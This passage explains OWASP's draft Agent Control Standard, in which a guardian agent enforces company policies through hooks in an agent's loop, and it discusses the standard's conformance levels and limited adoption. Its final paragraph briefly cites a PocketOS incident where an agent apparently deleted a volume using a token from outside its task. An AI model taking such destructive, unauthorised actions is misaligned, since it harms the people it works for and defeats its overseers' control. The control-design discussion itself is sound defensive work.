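OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes how an agent platform should expose hooks and how safety policies can act through them. A hook is a point in the agent's loop, such as just before a tool call, where the platform pauses and passes information to other software. In the standard, the "observed agent" reports its next action to a "guardian agent", which applies the company's policies. According to the project's documentation, the company can then prevent or modify the action.

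To claim the relevant level of conformance with the draft specification, an agent platform must list the agent's components at the start of each session, before the hooks that carry content fire. A higher level requires the platform to report every change during the session, such as a newly connected tool. Other parts of the Agent Control Standard define a common format for logging decisions, as well as fields for recording where data came from, which a policy like CaMeL's would need.

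There is little evidence that anyone depends on the standard yet. Its documentation labels version 0.1 a public preview. Fogel (2026), in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, writes that the security company Pillar is adopting the standard across its platform, but Pillar is a founding contributor. No major agent product is known to enforce its policies through the standard. Buyers may also confuse it with Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, a separate project with the same initials and a similar aim.

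Wide adoption would make policies easier to enforce, but a company would still have to write good ones. At PocketOS, a hook that ran before each shell command could have passed the guardian the request to Railway to delete a volume. The guardian would have stopped it only if a policy already forbade such requests or required approval for any command that used a token from outside the task.
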